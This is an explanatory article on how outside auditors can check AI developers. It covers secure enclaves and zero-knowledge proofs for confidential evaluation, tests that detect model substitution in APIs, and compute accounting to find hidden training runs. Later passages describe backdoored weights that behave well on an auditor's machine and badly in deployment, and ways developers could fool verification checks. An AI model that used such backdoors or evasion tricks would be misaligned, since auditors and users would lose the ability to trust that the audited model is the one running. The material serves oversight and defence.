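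Very little of this cost comes from the protection itself. The model ran only about 10 per cent slower in the enclave than on the same number of processor cores without one. The enclave cost roughly twice as much because the researchers had to rent a machine twice the size, half of it reserved for the host system. The rest comes from running a language model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves on GPUs might bring the overhead down to about five times, but left that for later work.

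Compression is a more awkward problem for an auditor than price. The protocol includes an optional step in which an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement that the small version came from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then deploy the large version and cite the audit of the small one as a valid approximation. Their accuracy scores give reason to doubt that, since the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU, though part of the gap may be due to chance and to other differences in the set-up. The two versions had similar results on ToxicChat, at 2.4 and 2.6 per cent, but those figures represent only 12 and 13 replies to 500 prompts, far too few to show that compression leaves a model's safety unchanged. Someone still has to test whether the small model behaves like the original, because the signed statement proves only where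 it came from.

The prototype also required trust in Amazon, which supplied both the enclave technology and the cloud service. The two sides could repeat the audit on several vendors' enclaves, so that readers of the results could rely on whichever vendor they trusted. But each extra enclave would hold a copy of the weights and the tests, and a breach of any one could expose them. In 2025, an enclave could not yet span several GPUs, which a larger model would need.

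### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The first trials with GPU enclaves used PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined that lets outsiders run approved code on data or models they cannot see. In 2024 OpenMined tested it with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the pilot as, to their knowledge, the first practical test of H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

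Anthropic and the institute each set up a server holding its own file and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the mock versions, then submitted it with rules on inputs, outputs and how the program could run. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud then fetched the real files, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

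The files were all public. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and writing the computation together and approving it took the rest. A real audit would presumably take far longer to approve, because the code would be longer and lawyers and security staff would be involved. Trask and colleagues say the enclave itself reduces a GPU's performance by less than 5 per cent, a figure they took from other work.

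The pilot also exposed problems that would be worse with a larger model. The outside researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which did not matter for a public model but would for a proprietary one. Large models run on many GPUs, and the timing of messages between the GPUs might reveal proprietary details. Participants also found the security checks too technical and asked for something like the padlock browsers show beside a secure web address.

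*Double Blind Evals* would let each side redact parts of the code it uploads. This protects the architecture, but the other side must then approve code it has not fully read. The parties can reduce the risk by saying which standard functions the hidden parts use and keeping those parts in a sandbox.

A 2026 trial used weights and tests that were actually secret. Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 27 August that outside evaluators had begun testing one of its Gemini models against confidential benchmarks. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, Brundage's institute, tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. The tests ran in GPU enclaves on Google's cloud.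 According to OpenMined, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

This is much stronger evidence than the pilot, because both sides had something to lose and Google's security and legal staff had to agree to it. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap member of the Gemini family, so "frontier-class" is a generous description. The claim to be first comes from the partners themselves, and OpenMined's announcement gives no scores, running times or costs. Google supplied the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators relied on the enclave to keep Google out of computers in its own data centres. That is the right situation to test, but nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone tried to break in.

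Auditors may benefit from enclaves that companies build for other reasons. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves and publishes a policy that anyone can verify, listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. Anthropic has worked on similar technology, partly to protect its weights from theft. If developers start routinely running their largest models this way, auditors will have far less to set up. The US standards agency NIST plans to conduct evaluations with PySyft and use what it learns in voluntary standards.

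### Proving a score mathematically

A developer could also leave trusted hardware out of it and publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation gave a stated result and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. Suppose the developer has published a commitment C to its weights. The auditor supplies a set of tests T, and the developer reports a score R. The proof establishes the following statement:

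There is a set of weights W such that commit(W) = C and score(W, T) = R.

Anyone can check the proof without seeing W. A false score has a negligible chance of passing, provided the cryptography is sound and correctly implemented. Like an enclave, the proof does not show that C belongs to the model in use or that the tests were good.

Whoever makes the proof needs all the inputs to the computation. If the developer makes it, the developer has to see the tests, so the proof keeps only the weights secret. The auditor can withhold the tests until the developer has committed to the weights, so that the developer can't train that model on them. But the developer then sees the tests, so the auditor needs new ones every time, which is a serious drawback when good questions are expensive to write.

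The other difficulty is the amount of computation a proof requires. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations for 100,000 tokens, and a model a hundred times larger needs a hundred times as many. To make the proof, the developer has to carry out these operations, express them as equations over whole numbers, and do further cryptographic calculations on the equations. Mathematical shortcuts for multiplying large tables of numbers reduce the extra work per operation, but the total still grows with the size of the model. Checking the finished proof takes far less computation than making it.

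Language models also use steps that are hard to express as addition and multiplication, such as the exponentials that turn raw scores into word probabilities. Proof systems have to approximate these steps or look up their results in a table, and they usually round the weights to whole numbers on a fixed scale. The proof may then apply to a slightly different model from the one the developer runs, much as the Cambridge prototype tested a compressed copy.

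Schnabl and colleagues describe a 2024 system by South and colleagues, which generates such proofs for machine-learning models, as orders of magnitude slower than their own prototype. If that means at least a hundred times slower, the 15 hours for 100,000 tokens would become two months or more. Faster methods and generating proofs on GPUs would shorten this. Because larger models take longer to prove results about, proofs could be useful first for small models such as content filters, which are often much smaller than the chatbots they protect. A developer might prove a filter's score on a public test with a manageable amount of computing.

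### Supervised work on the developer's premises

The oldest method is to have auditors examine secret material where it is kept. In a clean room, they work on the developer's machines and cannot take files away. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer could show some material on site to only part of the audit team, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement.

Hurel and colleagues give the most detailed account of the security this would need, although they cover outside access in general, including remote access, and don't discuss clean rooms as such. They wrote it for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. For each of seven types of access, the report rates the security risks as low, medium or high. A high rating means that an attack would be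 much harder without that type of access.

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to read a model's internals as high risk for theft and accidental exposure. They also rate permission to change the internals as high risk, because it could be used to plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards, and they consider it the most dangerous type of access overall. Even ordinary queries rate high for helping people get round safeguards and medium for theft. The ratings, which they call indicative, rest on published research, reported incidents and expert judgement. Many of the incidents did not involve evaluators, so the ratings are a better guide to what could go wrong than to how often it does.

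The report pairs these risks with controls. Several match suggestions by Charnock and colleagues, such as accounts that expire and records of each session. Others include work environments that block exports, staff screening and a checklist for when the work ends. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data and to report any dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours of discovering it. The report also lists enclaves as a way to let evaluators work with weights, so a developer can combine an enclave with supervision.

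Nearly all of these measures protect the developer from the auditor. Some make it harder for the auditor to keep its tests secret, because a full record of each session includes the auditor's questions. The developer and auditor could leave the record with a third party, to be opened only if misuse is suspected, but they would then have to trust that party as well.

Supervised access is also hard to scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need scalable technical infrastructure and simpler bureaucracy. A visit takes time from expert auditors and the developer's staff, and they may have to repeat it whenever the model changes. Once both sides have approved the code, an enclave could run the same tests on each new version for little more than the price of the computing time.

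### Matching the method to the audit

| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Supervised work on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the weights hidden from the auditor? | Yes, unless the approved code leaks them | Yes | Only as far as the supervision works |
| Are the tests hidden from the developer? | Yes | No, if the developer makes the proof | Not on the developer's own machines, unless it adds an enclave |
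| Whom do the parties have to trust? | Chip makers, whoever checks the attestation, and the people who reviewed the code | The designers and programmers of the proof system | The individual auditors, and the developer's staff and machines |
| Best suited to | Fixed tests that the auditor wants to keep secret and reuse | Narrow claims about small models | Open-ended probing, confidential documents and interviews |
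| Poorly suited to | Following up surprises by hand; judging how a company is run | Large models; anything that is not a fixed calculation | Secret tests; frequent repetition; checks between rivals |

A clean room suits open-ended probing because the auditor can read an odd reply, look at the activations behind it, ask an engineer about it and try something else. In the PySyft pilot, both organisations approved the code before it ran, so testing a new idea would have required another round of approval. A zero-knowledge proof is even more restrictive, because the auditor has to define the whole calculation before the developer can prove its result.

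Enclaves could in principle allow more freedom. The two sides could approve a chat program that shows the model's replies only to the auditor. But the developer could not then supervise the auditor, who could ask a version of the model that never refuses for help with a weapon without anyone at the company knowing. The two sides could instead load an automated investigator, like the agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, into the enclave as part of the audit code. It could choose its own questions and release only a short report, which would protect both sides' secrets fairly well. But that agent often failed to find the hidden behaviour even with its best tool, and people reading a short report would have no transcript to check for what it had missed.

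None of the three methods would satisfy rival states at present. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into enclaves, especially where an attacker controls the machine, as a state hosting its own hardware would. Trials so far have also relied on chips and cloud services from American companies, which a Chinese developer would have little reason to trust with its weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use, allowing for operators who might subvert attestation. Fifteen of the twenty already had some commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid dependence on another country's chips, but only for models small enough that the proof is practical to compute.

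## Checking that the audited model is the one in use

An enclave can certify that a particular copy of a model earned a particular score. Customers, however, use a live service that the developer keeps changing. Suppose an auditor finds that a model does not help users carry out cyberattacks. Any of five ordinary changes could undo that finding:

- further training alters the weights;
- a new system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, makes the model more accommodating;
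- a looser filter lets through replies that it used to block;
- a new routing rule sends some questions to a cheaper model that nobody audited;
- a new tool lets the model run the code it writes.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. This can also happen by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that stopped Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely next words. The bug went undetected for weeks, and the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

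Auditors have three main ways to check a live service.

| | Commitment and attestation | Statistical comparison | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | Fingerprints of the audited files; signed statements from the machines that serve customers | Answers from the service; a reference copy of the model, or answers from one | A sample of prompts and answers, the weights, the settings and a trusted machine |
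| What the auditor gets | A match or a mismatch | A verdict on whether the service differs from the reference, with a known rate of false alarms | A measure of how far the answers depart from what the model should have produced |
| Main limit | Covers only the files and machines included | Can miss small or rare changes | Requires access to the weights and details of how the service ran |

Most research on statistical comparison and recomputation concerns companies that host open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, for paying customers. Anyone can download the original weights of these models and use them as a reference. An auditor of a closed model needs the developer's help to get a reference.

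### Matching the weights to a fingerprint

The auditor records a cryptographic commitment to the weights during the audit. Each machine that serves customers later signs a statement of the weights and software it has loaded, using the same kind of attestation as an enclave. If the weights in that statement match the commitment, the machine has loaded exactly the audited files.

A mismatch, however, doesn't show whether the change matters. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. The new file has a completely different fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically.

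*IMMACULATE* (2026) offers a way around this. The developer publishes a commitment to the full-precision model but may run a version that uses less compute. Each time this version generates a word, the server records a commitment to the raw scores used to select it. The developer then proves, for queries the auditor selects, how far those scores were from the full-precision model's. The auditor can accept the version in use if the differences stay within an agreed limit.

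A match also doesn't cover machines that never report to the auditor. A developer could attest to a thousand servers and send some of its customers to others. Requiring an attested machine to sign every answer could make unsigned answers easy to spot. The fingerprints would also have to cover the system prompt, filters, routing rules and tool settings, since these can all change without changing the weights. The whole method also depends on the hardware being trustworthy. Ansari lists a company that subverts attestation, or lies about which model it runs, among the threats that oversight of models in use must withstand.

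### Comparing answers with a reference model

Without signed statements, an auditor can still send questions to the service and compare its answers with those of a reference model. Language models usually pick words partly at random, so the auditor has to compare the overall pattern of answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave this approach a firm statistical basis. In their simulations, they drew an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts from both models. They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same token. They then calculated a distance:

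D = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and a service answer)

If the two models are the same, D should be close to zero. To see how large D can get by chance, the auditor draws pairs of samples from the reference model alone and calculates D for each pair. The test flags the service if its D is larger than 95 per cent of these, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent.

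The test detected quantized and watermarked versions of models with a median power of 77.4 per cent, where power is the probability of flagging a service that differs. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. More than half the time, it also detected a Llama model that had been fine-tuned with a single pass through the training data.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as a different company's model would have. Each test cost less than a dollar. The results don't show why a service differed. The cause could be quantization, a watermark or a mistake in the settings. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and its services passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no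 company saw the results before publication.

Later work found the method less dependable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reported that its power to detect quantization in smaller models stayed below 20 per cent and was usually close to 5 per cent, no better than the typical false-alarm rate. Differences in the software companies use to run models could also produce false results, even when the model was the same.

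A dishonest company can make detection harder still by using a cheaper model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this tactic with a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt on a reference copy and notes where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly across prompts.

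*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to detect partial substitution without accusing honest companies. Honest companies run the same model at different temperatures (a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words), discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts. These choices shift all the answers together, whereas occasional substitution adds a few answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. *API-TAIL* gives each answer a score:

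z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how unlikely the t-th token was under the claimed model (the negative logarithm of its probability), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance sₜ would have if the model had chosen the token itself. The method finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit on that count, the auditor runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that each exceeds in only 5 per cent of simulated audits, and uses the highest of these counts.

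The researchers tested this on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 per cent. The table shows how often the method detected substitution for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 requests with ordinary user settings.

| Model secretly substituted | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
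| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, on another company's service | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, on its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row matters most for an audit of a developer, because it resembles the case of a company that still uses its previous model for some customers. The method almost always missed the substitution, and doubling the number of requests did not help at the 10 per cent rate. This failure may not be typical, because the row covers one model from one developer, and the method did much better with the same two models when the researchers requested short answers at a fixed temperature. The researchers also built the mixtures themselves, combining a substitute's real answers with answers they generated from the claimed model on their own machines.

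With the same calibration, the older tests that *API-TAIL* adapted for comparison never detected substitution at a rate of 10 per cent. This suggests that a test that tolerates honest variation can lose most of its power, although the comparison covered only short answers and TokenRhythm has an interest in its own method.

*API-TAIL* has to run the claimed model to calculate probabilities, so an outsider cannot use it on a closed model. *KBF* (2026) instead compares a reseller with the developer's official service, using questions near the edge of what the model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a company money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where the model was the same. With only 16 comparisons, however, a test with a true false-alarm rate of 17 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none. The method also would not reveal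 a change the developer made to the official service, because that service is the reference.

An auditor could avoid this problem by collecting reference answers during the audit and comparing later answers with them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a test of this kind, which checks only whether a model has changed since an earlier date. The test is designed to be cheap enough to run often.

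### Why the same model gives different numbers

An auditor who has the weights and reruns a prompt may not get exactly the same answer, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. It calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. But it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it rounds 100.8 up.

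A language model performs billions of such additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how the work is divided among chips. It can also depend on how busy the service is, because servers process several customers' requests together in batches. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change a word when two candidates have almost the same score, and everything after that word may then differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, always choosing the most likely word, gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same prompt.

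*MarginGate* (2026) found that batching rarely changed the word a model chose, and that the changes occurred where the leading candidates were nearly tied. On a small Llama model, carefully rechecking about 19 per cent of the steps was enough to make the answers fully repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, have adopted methods that remove this variation. A company could therefore make its service repeatable by accepting some loss of speed, but an auditor can't assume that it has.

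### Recomputing answers within a tolerance

To recompute an answer, the auditor feeds the prompt and the service's answer through a trusted copy of the model. This is faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the words at once. The auditor then has to decide whether any differences are small enough to be rounding errors.

The token-based method in *DiFR* uses the way many services choose words. The model gives each possible next token a raw score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If the service discloses the seed, the starting value for its random numbers, the auditor can reproduce them and calculate a gap for each token:

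gap = (highest total in the auditor's calculation) − (total for the token the service chose)

If the auditor and the service chose the same token, the gap is zero. If the auditor's total is 14.20 for "river" and 14.19 for "stream", and the service chose "stream", the gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 3 probably has another cause.

To set a tolerance, the auditor runs the approved model on trusted machines and records the gaps that arise from rounding alone. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and chooses a threshold that honest runs rarely exceed. Karvonen and colleagues did this on several combinations of chips and software, and measured how well their method worked with false alarms held to 1 per cent.

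The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When the service ran the model it claimed to run, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished models quantized to 4 bits from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

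The choice of honest machines affected what the method could detect. When the researchers allowed for the differences between two types of chip, the basic score could no longer reliably detect a small increase in temperature on the largest model. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps restored much of the performance. They also left one honest program out of the main comparison because its differences were as large as those from 8-bit working memory. Setting a tolerance therefore partly means deciding which changes to permit, and a developer that helps choose the "honest" machines could widen that tolerance.

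*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's activations instead. While the service writes an answer, it records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones. The auditor then compares the record with values from a trusted copy of the model. The record takes up only 258 bytes per 32 tokens.

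In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 serious mismatches among the 128 values, while changes to the prompt produced at least 67. The researchers set the limit at 38 and reported no false positives or false negatives. They chose their limits after looking at these error statistics, so a perfect score on the same tests is less impressive than it sounds. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, so telling the two apart might be reliable only when the auditor uses the same hardware and software as the service.

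A record of activations can show that an answer is consistent with the model, but not that the model wrote it. A company could write the answer with a cheap model, run it through the expensive one and submit the genuine activations. This would still save money, since reading an answer costs less than writing it. The token-based method in *DiFR* guards against this because the seed almost completely determines which words should appear.

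*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) aims to remove the tolerance, so that the check becomes pass or fail. Its researchers exactly reproduced models' outputs from four types of NVIDIA chip when they knew the hardware, software versions, weights, division of work and batch size. *IMMACULATE* calls exact reproduction infeasible, but the two papers make different assumptions about what a company records. Most of the necessary details stay fixed while a service runs, so the main extra burden is logging the batch size. Exact checks would also prevent someone from hiding stolen information in variations that a tolerance would allow.

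With a closed model, the trusted machine has to protect the developer's weights and the customers' conversations. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does the recomputation inside an enclave, with a tolerance that depends on the number format. For agreements between rival states, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Nobody has yet built such a system and tested it against a determined state. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to fool partial recomputation is an open problem.

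### How many answers to check

Auditors don't need to recompute every answer. If a fraction f of answers is false, the chance that n random checks catch at least one follows from the same calculation as for the falsified training logs:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false answer, the auditor must check at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) answers, where f is the fraction that are false. That means 299 checks if 1 per cent of answers are false, and 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are. The total number of answers hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so this is practical even for a service with millions of users.

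The formula assumes that the auditor selects answers at random and that a check never misses a false one. If a check catches a false answer only half the time, the auditor needs 598 checks instead of 299. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 30 false alarms in 2,995 checks of an honest service, and the auditor would need a more precise test to clear them.

The token-based method in *DiFR* doesn't fit the formula well, because it usually needs hundreds or thousands of tokens to produce a result. An auditor who pools tokens from many answers may not notice that one answer in a hundred came from another model. Another method in the paper compares compressed activations and can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens, so it is better suited to checking single answers.

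Random selection fails if the company can recognise a check. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone can test an open-weight model today by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a shared seed. But a dishonest company could serve the right model only for requests with that setting. It is safer to select answers from real customer traffic after the company has delivered them and committed to its records. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model using computers its organisers did not control, applied this principle with *TOPLOC*. The computers' owners could not tell which outputs the project would check, and the project rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work.

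Even perfect random checks are poor at finding rare, targeted changes. If a company treats one request in a million differently, an auditor needs about three million checks to have a 95 per cent chance of catching one. An auditor who suspects that one group of customers gets a different model should sample that group separately.

### Changes that fingerprints can miss

Much of this research aims to protect customers from paying for one model and getting another. *API-TAIL* deliberately tolerates default system prompts, and *AgentProv* (2026) identifies models by their choice of tools rather than their written answers, because system prompts cause tests of written answers to report substitutions that never happened. For a safety auditor, however, a new system prompt may be the change worth catching.

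*TOPLOC* detected three added prompts, including a short one that told the model to always praise tacos. Ong and colleagues say that minor prompt changes and slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect, and they leave both to later research. Gao and colleagues did detect light fine-tuning, which is encouraging, but that fine-tuning updated all the weights of a small model. Their result does not show that a test would detect training that changes a model's behaviour only on a few dangerous topics.

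Recomputation can't show that a filter was switched on, because an unfiltered answer matches the model perfectly. It also can't reveal which tools the model could have used but didn't. To check these, the auditor has to inspect the settings and send requests that the safeguards should block. Neither *DiFR* nor *TOPLOC* has shown that it can verify services that use speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its words.

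Matching weights don't rule out a backdoor either, because the audited copy may already contain one. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which certifies that a service's calculations stay within a tolerance, states that its proofs don't cover backdoors. It cites research in which specially prepared weights turned harmless rounding differences into different answers. Such a model could behave well on the auditor's machine and badly on the company's, even though the files are identical and every calculation is within the tolerance. Auditors can reduce this risk by testing the model on the same hardware and software that customers will use.

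### Conclusions that expire

Since no single check covers everything, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach conditions to their conclusions and keep checking whether they still hold. A certificate might apply only to one version of the weights, with a particular set of filters, on the public service. If the developer gave the model a new tool, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed the change. Certificates could also expire on a fixed date to protect readers from unreported changes.

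How often auditors look at something would depend on how quickly it changes. They would examine what changes slowly, such as safety culture and security, once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor the service's behaviour and settings and alert the auditors when either departed from what they had certified. Other industries have similar rules, such as aviation, where a company must apply to amend its approval if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements.

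AI developers change their products far more often than aircraft makers do, and there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. The statistical distance between models' answers is a poor guide. When Gao and colleagues compared companies offering the same models, it explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the differences between their coding test scores. If every change cancelled a certificate, most services would be uncertified most of the time. Letting developers decide which changes matter would again require trusting them, which the audit was meant to avoid.

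As a workable compromise, the developer could report every change and automatically rerun a fixed set of the auditor's tests, with a full review only if the results move by more than an agreed threshold. The enclaves that evaluators used for Gemini could keep those tests secret between runs. But each risk would need its own threshold, because a two-point change in how often a model helps with a weapon may matter even if the same change on a general knowledge test is trivial.

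## Accounting for computing power

An auditor can compare or recompute answers only from models the auditor already knows about. To find out whether the developer has trained a second large model in another building, the auditor needs an independent total of something that training uses, and computing power is the best candidate.

Baker and colleagues compared the main ingredients of AI development by how specific they are to large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up. High-end AI chips rate highly on both measures. Datasets and algorithms fit on a disk that someone could carry out of the building, and electricity has so many other uses that a large bill is weak evidence of large-scale AI by itself. Chips are also countable, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them for months, usually in a few large data centres.

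### From a list of chips to an unexplained remainder

Compute accounting resembles checking a shop's stock against its sales. The auditor:

1. lists every chip the developer owns or rents, and where each one is;
2. calculates how much work the chips could have done over the period;
3. collects the developer's declarations of the work they did;
4. checks those declarations and subtracts the declared work from the capacity;
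5. investigates whatever is left.

Spot checks can test whether the developer's list of chips is accurate. If 5 per cent of the listed chips were not where the developer said, 59 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But checking listed chips can't reveal chips left off the list, so the auditor has to start from records kept by others, such as the manufacturer's sales records. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed.

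The capacity comes from a simple formula:

capacity = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an NVIDIA H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and a utilisation of 40 per cent:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day

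Over a year, that comes to about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the developer can explain all but 5 per cent of it, the unexplained remainder is about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The unexplained 5 per cent would be enough to train six models at the EU's threshold in a year. It would take about 19 months to pass California's, so an auditor who restarts the count each January could miss a training run that spans two calendar years.

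| Chips | Capacity in a year (FLOP) | 5% of capacity | Share that a 10²⁵ run would use | Share that a 10²⁶ run would use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.26 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 1.26 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.79% | 7.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.26 × 10²⁸ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.079% | 0.79% |

The same 5 per cent falls below both thresholds with 10,000 chips but exceeds both with a million. A fixed tolerance such as "95 per cent explained" therefore allows the largest developers to leave more computation unexplained, and a standard would work better if it limited the unexplained amount in FLOP.

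The inputs to the formula are uncertain. If the chips ran at 42 per cent utilisation rather than 40, they did 5 per cent more work than the auditor calculated, which is as much as the whole remainder. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Peak speed also varies, because an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Meta found that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day as the temperature changed. That variation is larger than a hidden run at the EU's threshold, which would use 0.79 per cent of the capacity of 100,000 chips. The formula can rule out an enormous hidden run, but the auditor needs better measurements to rule out one near the EU's threshold in a large fleet.

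### Three ways to reconcile the work with the chips

Baker and colleagues set out three methods of comparison. The simplest is to count the hours during which each chip was active, which electricity meters on the servers could record, and work out how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The auditor should assume a high utilisation here, because a developer could claim that its chips ran slowly when they ran fast, and use the spare hours for something else. But a high assumption penalises honest developers whose software is inefficient. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on the chips in the example. If the auditor assumes 50 per cent, the run accounts for only about 56 million, and an honest developer appears to be hiding a fifth of its computing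 time. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation that developers achieve in practice, and giving slower developers technical help to reach it.

The second method estimates the number of operations from electricity use:

total operations = ∫ power × operations per joule dt

An auditor then compares this total with the declared operations. The two can differ even when the declaration is honest, because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. The total for a run then depends on whether the repeated work is counted, which is an example of the counting problem that Bucknall raised. Running a finished model doesn't repeat work in this way by default, so the method suits it better than training. The number of operations per joule also varies with the type of calculation, the chip's speed and its temperature. Metering a whole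 data centre takes only a few standard meters, but the auditor then has to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Metering each chip is more precise but may require changes to the servers.

In the third method, the auditor checks whether the physical signature of each stretch of chip time, such as its pattern of power use, matches the work the developer declared for it. This makes it harder to pass off one kind of work as another, but the auditor has to know what signature the declared work should produce.

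All three methods fail if the declarations are false. A developer could declare work that it never did and use the computing time for something else, so the auditor also has to recompute samples of the declared work. Methods such as *DiFR* could do this for customers' queries, but training runs need separate methods.

Some computing power will always be unaccounted for, because chips break, sit idle and repeat failed jobs. Baker and colleagues propose that the auditor first ask for an explanation, then inspect the site or project in question more closely, and only later demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case between states, the auditor could ask for a cluster to stop work during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that nobody can benefit from a series of violations that are each too small to prove.

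### Telling training from other work

An auditor looking for a hidden training run wants to set aside the chips that were only running finished models for customers or doing other work, such as weather simulations. Running a finished model, called inference, consists of forward passes, in which the model turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. These extra phases affect a chip's power draw, temperature and pattern of memory use.

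NVIDIA's chips already report quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these once a second on nine types of chip. They used 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work to build a program that recognises training. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time, and it needs no access to the model or the data. Reading these quantities doesn't measurably slow the chip, whereas an earlier method that used detailed profiling made the work 13 to 54 times slower.

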